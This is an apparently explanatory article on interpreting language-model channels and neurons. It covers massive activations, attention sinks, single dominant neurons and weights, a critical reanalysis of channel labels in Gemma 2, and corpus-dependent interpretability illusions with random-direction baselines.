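The values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of only 14.6. To test whether these values matter, the researchers changed them at the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as usual. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. But when the researchers set the massive activations to their averages over the 100 sequences, accuracy stayed at 69% and the model predicted text as well as before.

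These values therefore act as *biases*, constants that the model adds whatever the input. If a value can be replaced with its average without making the model perform worse, it carries almost no information about the passage in which it occurs, so the channel's top passages are a poor basis for a label.

Tokens with massive activations usually become *attention sinks*, which receive a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the normalization before each attention block. A few massive values account for nearly all of the vector's size, so rescaling it shrinks every other channel almost to zero and leaves nearly the same vector for every text. Many attention heads can learn to recognize this vector and attend to it when no earlier token is relevant, since a head's attention must still add up to 1.

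### How the extreme values arise

Sun and colleagues trace the extremes to the way a gated neuron multiplies two readings of one vector. If SiLU leaves the first reading unchanged, the activation is $(g_j \cdot h)(u_j \cdot h)$, where $h$ is the normalized vector that enters the block. Doubling $h$ then quadruples the activation. Adding up all the neurons gives a quadratic formula for each output channel, and in the channels with massive activations a single direction $s$ dominates it:

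$$y_c \approx \lambda_c\, (s \cdot h)^2$$

The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all these channels, while the constant $\lambda_c$ differs, so the channels rise together in fixed proportions. Few tokens are affected because most vectors have almost no component along $s$.

A first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector toward $s$. Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary token in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, although they rarely do so elsewhere. Periods and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, so something similar happens to them. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, also found that first tokens and later tokens reach their large values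 in different ways.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* gives a related explanation based on averaging. Later tokens mix information from many tokens, which evens out their vectors, while the first token has nothing to mix. In Llama-2-7B, the researchers stopped the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a new attention sink. Amplifying that token's deviation from the average vector had the same effect, but only making its vector longer did not. The explanation also covers why repeated words can set off massive activations, because averaging copies of the same vector evens nothing out.

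Normalization can also contribute to extreme values. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, studied Qwen3-4B, where these values emerge in layer 7. In that layer, the learned scaling factors in the normalization before the feed-forward block amplify the first token much more than other tokens. The feed-forward block then produces most of the remaining amplification.

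A channel's extreme values may not come from a single neuron. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of feed-forward block. The largest activation was 3,818 with gated neurons and 3,369 with an older ungated type. It was 637 in a model with only attention blocks and 688 in one with a single linear map in place of each feed-forward block. In those last two models the values built up over many layers, so a search for a single responsible neuron would have found nothing.

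### From channel 894 to neuron 1417

Mao and colleagues give the most detailed trace of a channel's extreme values to a single neuron, in Llama-3.2-1B. They fed the model five strings, each made of five tokens drawn at random from its multilingual vocabulary, without a start marker. Because the strings were random, their meaning can't explain the extreme values.

They then compared the vectors entering and leaving the second layer's feed-forward block. In the string they show in detail, the first token was the Czech word "stejně" ("equally" or "anyway"). On this token, channel 894 of the block's input was 8.807, and no other channel exceeded 2 in magnitude. On the other four tokens, channel 894 was 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029. Only the first token had massive activations in the block's output.

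To test whether channel 894 triggers massive activations, the researchers filled the input vector with random numbers instead of using text. They drew the numbers from a distribution that occasionally produces large values, gave each a random sign, and swapped the largest into channel 894. The block's output showed massive activations. It did not when they swapped the largest number into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead.

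A theorem about large inputs connects the channel to particular neurons. Let channel $i$ of the input have the value $x$, and hold the other channels fixed. As $x$ grows, the first reading of neuron $j$ approaches $g_{ji}x$ and the second approaches $u_{ji}x$, where $g_{ji}$ and $u_{ji}$ are the neuron's two input weights for channel $i$. SiLU passes the first reading if it is positive and removes it if it is negative. The activation is therefore close to $g_{ji}u_{ji}x^2$ when $g_{ji}$ is positive, and negligible by comparison otherwise. For the whole block,

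$$y \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \omega_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,\lVert v_j \rVert & \text{if } g_{ji} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v_j$ is the list of the neuron's output weights and $\omega_j$ is the same list scaled to length 1. The output is thus a fixed mixture of the neurons' output weights, multiplied by $x^2$.

For channel 894, neuron 1417 accounts for nearly all of the mixture, so its output weights alone nearly reproduce the block's output. The share of 0.9998 given earlier is its squared coefficient divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients, and no other input channel has a mixture more concentrated in a single neuron. For the other 8,191 neurons, the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients is about 1.4% of the size of neuron 1417's coefficient.

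The figure of 0.9998 comes from the weights alone and describes what would happen in one block's neurons if channel 894 became extremely large. It is neither a tail share, which requires ranking activations over a corpus, nor the share $r_j$ of a particular value, which requires the neuron's actual activations. There is some evidence that the figure also holds at realistic inputs. Mao and colleagues list a neuron only if its output weights have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the block's average output on first tokens, which means that more than 81% of that average output's squared length lies in the neuron's direction.

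Llama-3.2-1B is also the only one of their six models with a single dominant neuron. LLaMA-2-7B, QwQ-32B, Ministral-3-3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each have two, and Qwen2.5-1.5B has three. In three of the six models the trigger channel has to be very negative rather than very positive. When a model has more than one dominant neuron, those neurons have similar output weights, so their top passages may be similar too, but no single neuron is the source.

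Another of their experiments complicates the claim that channel 894 alone controls the outcome. In ten ordinary sentences, they replaced the channel's value on the first token and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. It normally received 89%, and the share stayed near that level for every replacement value down to −2.5. It fell to about 46% only at −7.5 and below, so the sink doesn't require a large positive value in channel 894. Yet ordinary tokens with values between −0.8 and 1.0 in that channel had no massive activations. If the first token remains a sink at 0, something else about its vector must help.

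### The dispute over SiLU

Mao and colleagues tested and rejected Sun and colleagues' assumption that SiLU barely changes its inputs on tokens with massive activations. They compared SiLU's inputs and outputs across all the neurons of the block. If the assumption held, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be close to 1.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
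| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately fits the assumption. Sun and colleagues demonstrated the assumption for that model in their main analysis and noted that other models differ in detail. The assumption clearly fails for the block as a whole in the two Qwen models, one of which is QwQ-32B.

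The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. The test covers thousands of neurons, most of which contribute nothing to the extreme values. The quadratic formula requires SiLU to leave the input unchanged only for the few neurons that write them, and the theorem of Mao and colleagues implies that this happens when the input is large enough. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input. They differ over whether the extreme values are triggered by a single channel or by a direction that may mix many channels. The experiment with replaced values suggests that other channels play some part.

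### Single weights

Oh, Shin and Oh (*House of Cards*, 2024) fed models a start marker and recorded which neurons in the relevant feed-forward block were most active. In Llama-2-7B these were neurons 7890 and 10411, the same two that Mao and colleagues later derived from the weights.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces extreme values to single weights. According to a summary by Apple, where the work was done, the method is to run one input through the model and look for a spike in the values entering a block's output matrix and another in the values leaving it. The first spike identifies the neuron, and the second identifies the channel. The weight that joins them is $w_{cj}$ in the decomposition above. Removing one such weight from Llama-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about a thousandfold, whereas removing thousands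 of other unusually large weights did little harm.

| Model | Layer | Most active neurons on the start marker | Critical weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 7890, 10411 | neuron 7890 into channel 2533 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 7678, 8811 | neuron 7678 into channel 4743 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 7310, 8572 | neuron 7310 into channel 2070 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 808, 340 | neuron 808 into channels 525, 1113 and 1693 |

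The neuron in the last column is the most active one in every row, and channels 2533 and 4743 are among those with massive activations. Agreement between such different methods is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. But more than one neuron can write to the same channel. Apple's list for OLMo-7B has four critical weights, from four neurons in four different layers, and all four lead into channel 269. Someone who traced that channel only at an early layer could miss the neurons that write to it later.

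Oh and colleagues also tested how much a model's accuracy depends on these neurons. Disabling the five most active neurons in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B cut its average accuracy on five tests from 73% to 39%. When they instead disabled every neuron in that layer except those five, accuracy fell only to 71%. In Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single neuron was nearly enough to preserve accuracy. Models of 70 billion parameters or more needed about 30.

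Which channels are largest varies from one training run to another. McClendon and colleagues compared three copies of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and the copies had none of their three largest channels in common.

### Why the word at the top is the wrong label

Suppose a researcher ranks the activations of one of these channels in Llama-3.2-1B over a thousand random strings without start markers. The top of the list would consist almost entirely of first tokens, because almost any word in first position produces a similar value. "Stejně" could well be on the list, even though it would produce an ordinary value in third position. A reader who saw several Czech or Polish words near the top might mislabel the channel "Slavic adverbs".

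The mistake is harder to notice in real text because documents tend to open with titles, names and capitalized words. The top passages would therefore support labels such as "proper names" or "headings". In LLaMA2-7B the list would also contain periods, which suggests "ends of sentences", although only the first period in a text has massive activations. Moving the word to a later position and putting an unrelated word in its original place are two quick checks that expose such labels.

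Adding a start marker to a text can change which tokens have massive activations. Oh and colleagues ran the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through several models. In Llama-2-7B without a marker, "Summer" and the first period had massive activations. Adding a marker at the start moved them from "Summer" to the marker, but the period kept them. In Mistral-7B, adding the marker removed them from the period. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had no massive activations without a marker, but the marker triggered them in any position. Two people running the same corpus through the same model could therefore write different labels if only one of them used a marker.

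The neuron responds to the same tokens as the channel, and for the same reason, so tracing the extreme values to it does not fix a faulty label. A description such as "active on the first token, whatever it is" fits both the neuron and the channel's extreme values.

### What the values are for

Researchers disagree about why models develop massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* treats them as biases for attention. As evidence, it reports that a small GPT-2 model trained with an extra learned key and value for each attention head to attend to performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations.

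*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations limit gradients during training. A token that receives a lot of attention also receives large gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights, from all the tokens that attend to it. Normalization divides a token's gradient by the size of its vector, so a very large vector makes the gradient smaller. A modification that directly weakens these gradients suppressed massive activations but left attention sinks in place, as the theory predicts. McClendon and colleagues add that the damping depends on the size of the whole vector. In a small model they trained, removing the largest channel on the sink token changed the vector's size by only about 5%. This explanation therefore doesn't require a single channel to dominate.

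*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that large activations push a network's internal vectors away from the points at which neurons switch on or off, so small changes to the input have less effect. In a small GPT model, 59% of predictions survived a deliberate attack on the input. Zeroing the four largest activations reduced this to 2%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57%. Zeroing the largest four also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage to the model.

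Sun and colleagues consider massive activations largely a by-product of where models apply normalization. When they retrained their 7-billion-parameter model with different normalization schemes, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, and the model predicted text at least as well as before. Attention sinks remained, so a model can form them without such large activations.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues the opposite. If the values arise because one stream has to serve as both scratchpad and final answer, a separate stream for the answer should make them unnecessary. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with such a stream, and they developed the same kind of outlier inside it, concentrated on the first token. Vemula takes this as evidence that the outliers are useful. But a 290-million-parameter comparison model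 that normalized the vectors used in attention had no such concentration on the first token and predicted text about as well. The experiment therefore shows that models readily form these outliers, but it doesn't establish that they need them.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing two kinds of experiment. Zeroing massive activations in a finished model severely damages its performance because all its later layers adapted to them during training. Training a new model without them does little or no harm to performance, since its layers never learn to depend on them.

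## Reading the contexts: a worked case from Gemma 2

A tail share shows which channel dominates, and a trace shows what writes its values. Someone still has to read the passages to find out what the channel responds to, and the layout of the passages affects which themes a reader notices.

### Laying out and grouping the entries

Each entry should show the activation, the marked peak token, the text before it, a little of the text after it, and the token's position in the original document.

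A unit may respond to a phrase rather than to the word on which it peaks, so the text before the peak matters. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) compares two SAE features whose labels both mention coffee. One, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", is active on "coffee" in any context. The other, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", is active mainly on tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank", and is inactive on "coffee" alone. A list of peak tokens without the preceding text could make the two features look alike.

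Researchers differ on how much text to show. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the SAE, shows five tokens on either side of the peak. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses spans of 32 tokens. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) shows all the text up to the peak and the 100 characters after it. Five tokens are enough for a phrase like "cup of coffee", but *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature that needs more because it is active on references to things the text has already mentioned. The first mention may be several paragraphs back, so that paper traces the activation back through the attention heads to the earlier tokens that contributed to it.

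A left-to-right model computes a token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so the text after a peak can't have caused it. Later text can still help a person work out what a passage is about, and the radiology study got slightly better labels with 100 characters of it than with 0, 10 or 250. But if a theme appears only after the peaks, the unit may be helping to predict the coming words from earlier ones, or the theme may be a coincidence.

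The activations should also come from the same input the reader sees. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) recomputed activations for snippets stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The median correlation between the new and stored values was only 0.082 without a start marker, but 0.978 with one.

Before looking for a theme, the reader should group the entries by token, position, document and template (wording that many documents share). If several entries have identical text up to and including the peak, they count as one example, as repeated start markers do, because a left-to-right model must give them the same activation. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) limits each document to one entry, using 64-token windows. This prevents one long text from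 filling the list, but a sentence that opens every document can still appear many times.

### How Roh and colleagues chose their channels

The study of Gemma-2-2b-it by Roh and colleagues, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, is good for practice because it includes whole prompts with their top tokens. It uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For each subject, the researchers took 100 questions, used 50 to identify important channels and kept the other 50 for evaluation.

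They first measured each channel's importance by setting channels to zero one at a time, in every layer, and recording the model's accuracy on the evaluation questions. Gemma normally answered 56.5% correctly. Zeroing the most damaging channel for each subject lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on average, the tenth most damaging by 4.1 and the hundredth by 2.3. In Qwen-3-8b, zeroing the most damaging channel lowered accuracy by 51.3 points. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because the researchers picked the worst of 2,304 results on the same 50 questions, where each question is worth two points.

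Since testing every channel is slow, they proposed a score that needs only activations:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l,\,n}\left|m_j(l,n)\right|$$

Here $m_j(l,n)$ is the average value of channel $j$ at layer $l$ over all tokens of prompt $n$, and there are $L$ layers and $N$ prompts. The score is the mean of the absolute values of these averages over all prompts and layers. They kept the 100 channels with the highest scores for each subject.

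These 100 included 89.39% of the channels that ranked in the top ten for damage. A random choice of 100 channels would include about 4.3% of them, so the score finds channels that matter. Zeroing the highest-scoring channel lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on average. This figure has no selection bias because the score doesn't depend on accuracy.

A channel can also score high because of one huge value at the start of the prompt. Channel 535 reaches 932 on the start marker and stays below about 15 on all other tokens in the printed prompts. If the average includes the marker, the marker alone would add about 9 to the channel's average in a 100-token prompt, which is close to the tenth-highest score in biology, 11.

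### The case for meaningful channels

Roh and colleagues argue that such channels are interpretable units that arise as the model specializes in different domains. They averaged each token's value over all layers and read the highest tokens in each prompt. Four channels are central to their case:

| Channel | Highest tokens in the printed prompts | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 334 | start marker (2,048), "The" (324), "biology" (147), "Krebs", "cellular" | domain and topic |
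| 1068 | "the", "is", "to", "of" | function words |
| 2106 | "ATP", "phosphorylation", "fatty", "glycerol" | biological terms |
| 1046 | 0, 5, 2, "{" | numbers and symbols |

They then looked at each channel's 100 highest-activation tokens across a whole subject, leaving out special tokens such as the start marker. For channel 334, 84% of these were biological terms in the biology set and 53% were mathematical terms in the mathematics set. For channel 2106, 73% were biological terms in biology, but most were general words in mathematics. For channel 1046, 34% were numbers and 19% were variables in mathematics, and there was no clear specialty in biology.

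Other results support the idea that some channels are tied to a subject. Channel 2106 had a variance of 80 in biology and 34 in mathematics, while channel 1046 had a variance of 60 in biology and 92 in mathematics. Zeroing a subject's own tenth-ranked channel lowered the score by 3.4 points, compared with 1.8 points for the tenth-ranked channel of a randomly chosen other subject. Channel 4055 in Llama-3.1-8b-it resembles channel 334 and ranks fifth in both biology and mathematics.

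However, eight of the ten highest-scoring channels are the same in biology and mathematics. One of them is channel 1807, which Roh and colleagues describe as specialized in programming, based on the computer science questions. In the biology and mathematics prompts, its top tokens are "Answer", "questions" and line breaks.

### Reading channel 334 again

The paper prints the ten highest tokens of channel 334 for four prompts, two in each subject. All four open with the same sentence, which announces multiple-choice questions about high school biology or mathematics. Grouped by the text up to the peak, some of the 40 entries look like this:

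| Value | Place | Text up to the peak | Printed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,043.9 | start marker | (none) | all four |
| 325.6 | opening sentence | **The** | all four |
| 131.3 | opening sentence | … about high **school** | all four |
| 147.3 | opening sentence | … about high school **biology** | both biology prompts |
| 146.6 | opening sentence | … about high school **mathematics** | both mathematics prompts |
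| 142.6 | question | What is the **probability** | one mathematics prompt |
| 130.0 | question | Energy is **harvested** | one biology prompt |

The values in the first five rows repeat exactly from prompt to prompt because a left-to-right model computes the same values for the same opening text. At least 19 of the 40 entries come from the start marker and the opening sentence, and those 19 contain only six distinct contexts. Finding "biology" in both biology prompts therefore doesn't count as a replication. The two subject names also follow the same words at the same position, so we can't tell from their similar values whether the channel responds to the subject or to any word in that position.

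Channel 334 is also high on nearly everything, with an average magnitude of 115 in biology. In the prompt about lipids, "questions" has a value of 118, the question mark 116 and "the" 121. The value for "biology" is only about 28% above the average. De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtract the mean activation of their corpus before scoring how well a text matches a direction, because the component that all tokens share can otherwise inflate the match. Subtracting 115 here would leave "biology" at 32, "questions" at 3 and the start marker at about 1,930.

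The words from the questions themselves are better evidence. They include "lipids", "hydrophobic", "probability" and "triangle", but also "harvested", "stages", "chosen" and "approximate". A channel whose activation was slightly higher on any content word would produce much the same list, since the content words available are biological in biology questions and mathematical in mathematics questions.

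### The other three channels

Channel 1046 shows why the sign matters. Roh and colleagues choose channels by absolute value but list tokens by signed value. In a question about the area of a triangle, the channel's highest value is 0.4 and its tenth highest is −6.3, so it is at −6.3 or below on every token outside the top ten. The channel is closest to zero on the digits and spaces at the top of the list, and its high score comes from the strongly negative values on the rest of the prompt. "Negative on most tokens, but less so on numbers" would fit this prompt better than "active on numbers". To label the extremes, we would need to read the tokens where the channel is most negative, which the paper doesn't list.

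Channel 1068 has high values, about 40 to 65, on function words in all four prompts. But function words are also the most frequent words in English, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links outlier channels in language models to frequent tokens. Testing rare function words such as "whereas" and frequent content words such as "people" would help to distinguish the label "function words" from the label "frequent tokens".

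Channel 2106 is the strongest candidate of the four. Its values are positive, its top tokens come from the questions and not from the shared opening, and they change with the question while staying within biochemistry. "Biology" isn't in its top ten tokens for either biology prompt. The top ten for the prompt about lipids includes "solid" and "tails", so the label could be too narrow. Chemistry questions without any biology would show whether the channel responds to substances in general.

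### Base rates

If 84% of a channel's top tokens are biological terms, we can compare that with the *base rate*, which is the share of biological terms among all tokens in the same prompts. Dividing the first share by the second shows how many times more common these terms are among the top tokens than in the prompts overall. The paper gives the shares among the top tokens but no base rates.

The printed prompts allow a rough estimate of the base rates. About 15 of the 75 words in the prompt about lipids are biological, or 20%, so 84% would be about four times the base rate. Gemma 2 treats each digit as a token, and digits make up about 15% of the prompt about the triangle and nearly a quarter of one about tens digits. The 34% share of numbers for channel 1046 is therefore only about 1.4 to 2.3 times the base rate. Two or three prompts are too few for a firm figure, but counting every token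 in all 50 prompts would be easy.

Comparing channels within a subject also helps, because they share a base rate. In biology, 44% of channel 1046's top tokens are general words, so at most 56% can be biological terms, well below the 84% for channel 334. In mathematics, 54% of channel 2106's top tokens are general words, so at most 46% can be mathematical terms, compared with 53% for channel 334. The evidence that channel 334 favors the subject's vocabulary is therefore good in biology and weak in mathematics.

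The classification is biased toward subject terms. Roh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the tokens from a list, without their contexts, and instructed it to prioritize the subject's own classes. The class for variables also includes the letters that label the answer options, which appear in every question regardless of subject. Applying the same classifier to all tokens would give a base rate with the same bias, so the ratio to that base rate would still be usable.

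Repeated text may also inflate the shares. The paper doesn't specify whether the 100 tokens are distinct words or occurrences. Occurrences seem likelier, because 73% of one channel's top 100 in Gemma-2-9b-it are numbers, mostly digits, and there are only ten different digits. If they are occurrences, the count must have excluded the opening "The", since 50 copies at 325.6 would fill half the list and 84% of the biology list is biological terms. The subject's name in the opening sentence could still supply up to 50 of the 100 entries. If it did, only 3 of the other 50 entries in mathematics would be mathematical terms, compared with 34 of 50 in biology. Removing the opening sentence before counting would show how much the repetition inflates the shares.

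### Topic marker, position channel or both

Channel 334 could be a topic marker, a position or bias channel, or both. A topic marker would rise on words that belong to the subject of the text, wherever they appear. A position or bias channel would have a huge value at the start of the text and a nearly constant one elsewhere, and the differences among later words would mean nothing.

The start marker and the first word clearly fit the second description, since "The" has a value of 326 in first position, while "the" has about 121 later on. But position alone doesn't easily explain why "lipids" reaches 148 when other words in the same prompt are near 116. The third description fits the printed values best, provided the smaller effect concerns the topic and not content words in general.

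Four changes to the prompts would separate the descriptions:

| Change | Topic marker | Position or bias channel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the prompt with a different, non-topical word | near 115 | near 325 | near 325 |
| Replace "biology" in the opening with "carpets" | falls toward 115 | stays near 147 | falls toward 115 |
| Move "lipids" to a later place in its question | stays near 148 | follows the new position | stays near 148 |
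| Put "lipids" into a mathematics question at the same position | falls | stays the same | falls |

The last change also tests the rival label, because a channel for content words would keep "lipids" near 148 in a mathematics question.

A larger corpus allows a statistical version of the same comparison. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each hidden-state vector into four parts:

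$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The first part is the overall average, the second is the average deviation at position $t$, the third is the average deviation in document $c$, and the last is the remainder. The document averages clustered by topic. The positional part was large in GPT-2 and much smaller in Llama 2 on the same corpus, so a result from one model may not carry over to another.

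A researcher can also apply the formula to a single channel. A position or bias channel would have most of its size in $\mu$ and $\mathrm{pos}_t$, while a channel that is higher throughout biology texts would have a large $\mathrm{ctx}_c$. If a channel rises only on individual topical words, most of that variation would be in the remainder, so a small $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ doesn't rule out a topic marker. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures the fraction of hidden-state variance left over once the task and the current token are known, which can help here. For channel 334, one would compute this fraction given the token alone, then given both the token and the text's subject. If adding the subject hardly reduces the fraction, the channel responds to words and not to topics. The documents must begin in different ways, because under a shared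 template the position determines the word.

The masking results don't yet distinguish between the descriptions. Zeroing channel 334 everywhere removes its variation between words, but it also removes the value of 2,048 on the start marker, which is almost certainly a massive activation acting as a bias. In the base version of this model, Gemma-2-2B, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found that zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.05 to 101.73, while replacing them with their averages left it at 8.05. A fairer test would leave the start marker and the first word alone and set channel 334 to its average on all later tokens. If accuracy in biology then fell, that would show that it depends on the variation between words. If accuracy held, the damage from zeroing the whole channel must have come from losing the values on the start marker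 and first word, or from losing the constant level on later tokens.

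## How the corpus and the sample shape the top list

Roh and colleagues read their channels on exam questions, so they could only find themes that occur in exam questions. Every corpus has this limit, because a unit's top passages are only the highest-activating ones in the text someone ran through the model. The same unit's top passages can have a different theme in another corpus.

### Three themes for one channel

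Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, demonstrated this on BERT, a 2018 text model that processes a whole sentence at once. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the final-layer vector of a marker added at the start. They call the vector's 768 entries neurons, but these are channels.

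In the Quora data, the top sentences for channel 221 asked what songs mean, including "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone with only the Quora data would probably have labeled the channel "song titles".

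To see how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in 87 lists of ten sentences. Each list held the top sentences for a channel, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a list came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. A pattern had to fit at least three sentences to count.

| Type of list | Lists | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences that fitted a pattern |
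|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 of 10 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 of 10 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 of 10 |

Channels had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. The gap between 80% and 14% shows that sorting by activation produces patterns. But random directions produced them just as often, so a pattern is no evidence that a channel has a meaning of its own. The samples are small, so a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points between channels and random directions could have gone unnoticed.

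### Why the theme depends on the dataset

One reason is that the four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. So the Quora question that lies furthest along a direction is in a different region from the sentence from a novel that lies furthest along it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also compared the strength of a channel's top ten activations in two datasets. In 62% of cases, every sentence on one list had a higher activation than every sentence on the other, so a top ten drawn from the merged datasets would have shown only one of the themes.

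Separate regions explain why the themes differ. The researchers attribute the existence of themes to similar sentences lying close together. If a cluster of mathematics questions happens to lie at the far end of a direction, it will fill the top list, even when moving along that direction elsewhere in the space doesn't lead to more mathematics. They tested this by comparing each top sentence's similarity to its nearest neighbors with its similarity to the other top sentences. The two distributions overlapped more for lists with a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for lists without one (0.010). The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are small, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

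The annotators were another source of error. One of the six found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

A few odd sentences also appeared on many lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top-ten entries, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric accounted for 56 entries. A reader who goes through many channels may therefore mistake repeated sentences for independent evidence. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so these outliers didn't cause it.

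Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of channel-word pairs in a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. The words were mostly common ones such as "can", "is" and "are". A gradual trend like this would be hard to see in ten top sentences.

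### The same problem in newer models

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested SAE features of two newer models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and another language model scored how well the label predicted the feature's activations. They repeated this with text from four sources: the Pile (a large mixed collection often used for training), general web pages from a collection called C4, Wikipedia, and computer code.

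Average scores changed little between corpora, but the scores of individual features changed a lot. With one scoring method, the ten best-scoring features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 had almost nothing in common in either model. They overlapped less than two random sets of ten from a pool of 250 features, which share 0.4 features on average. Some differences between corpora are legitimate, since a feature for code should score badly on Wikipedia, but differences in subject matter can't easily explain so little overlap between two collections of general web text.

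Drawing a new random sample from the same corpus was often just as disruptive. The labels stayed similar on two standard measures of text similarity, so comparing labels from two runs would not have revealed the instability.

The experiment measured scores, not themes, so it doesn't directly repeat the BERT result. Each corpus was also small, with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens (320,000 tokens), and larger samples might give steadier scores. But the result means that a good score from one sample of one corpus is weak evidence for a particular label.

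### Random directions as a comparison

Comparing a unit's top list with random sentences is too easy a test, because almost any sorted list is more coherent than random sentences. A random direction is a better comparison because its top list is sorted the same way. If readers find themes in that list as often as in the unit's, the unit's theme may come from the corpus and the layout of the activation space. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that random directions showed themes as often as units did when the inputs were images.

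*Network Dissection* (2017) compared the units of AlexNet, an image network, with a fixed set of visual concepts and counted the distinct concepts they matched. It then rotated one layer's representation at random and repeated the count. The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. A random direction can still have a coherent-looking top list without matching any concept well enough to count as a detector.

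Whether units are more interpretable than random directions seems to depend on the layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation on newer image networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, units became less interpretable as the rotation increased. This did not happen in a layer without an activation function, which is the step that acts on each unit separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. The result suggests that random directions should be about as interpretable as residual-stream channels, as they were in BERT, but less interpretable than the neurons inside a feed-forward block. Channels with massive activations are an exception, because training has made those particular channels different from the rest.

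The comparison itself is simple. Draw one random number per channel from a normal distribution, scale the list to length 1, and multiply it with each token's vector to get an activation:

$$a(t) = \sum_c r_c\, x_c(t), \qquad \sum_c r_c^2 = 1$$

The top list for each random direction needs the same exclusions as the unit's list, and mixing the lists keeps the reader from knowing which is which. The main drawback is the extra reading time, because each random direction takes as long to read as a unit.

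Massive activations can distort this comparison. In the earlier invented example, channel A was 400 on every first token and all other values had a standard deviation of 1. A random direction typically gives channel A a weight of about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.022$, which adds or subtracts 8.8 on every first token. The largest activation among a million ordinary tokens would be about 4.9. Many random directions would therefore have only first tokens at one end of their ranking, and the reader would be comparing the unit with channel A again. Excluding first tokens from both lists avoids this.

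### Random models as a comparison

A random direction in a trained model still reflects what the model has learned. To find out whether a theme depends on training, a researcher can apply the whole procedure to a model with random weights.

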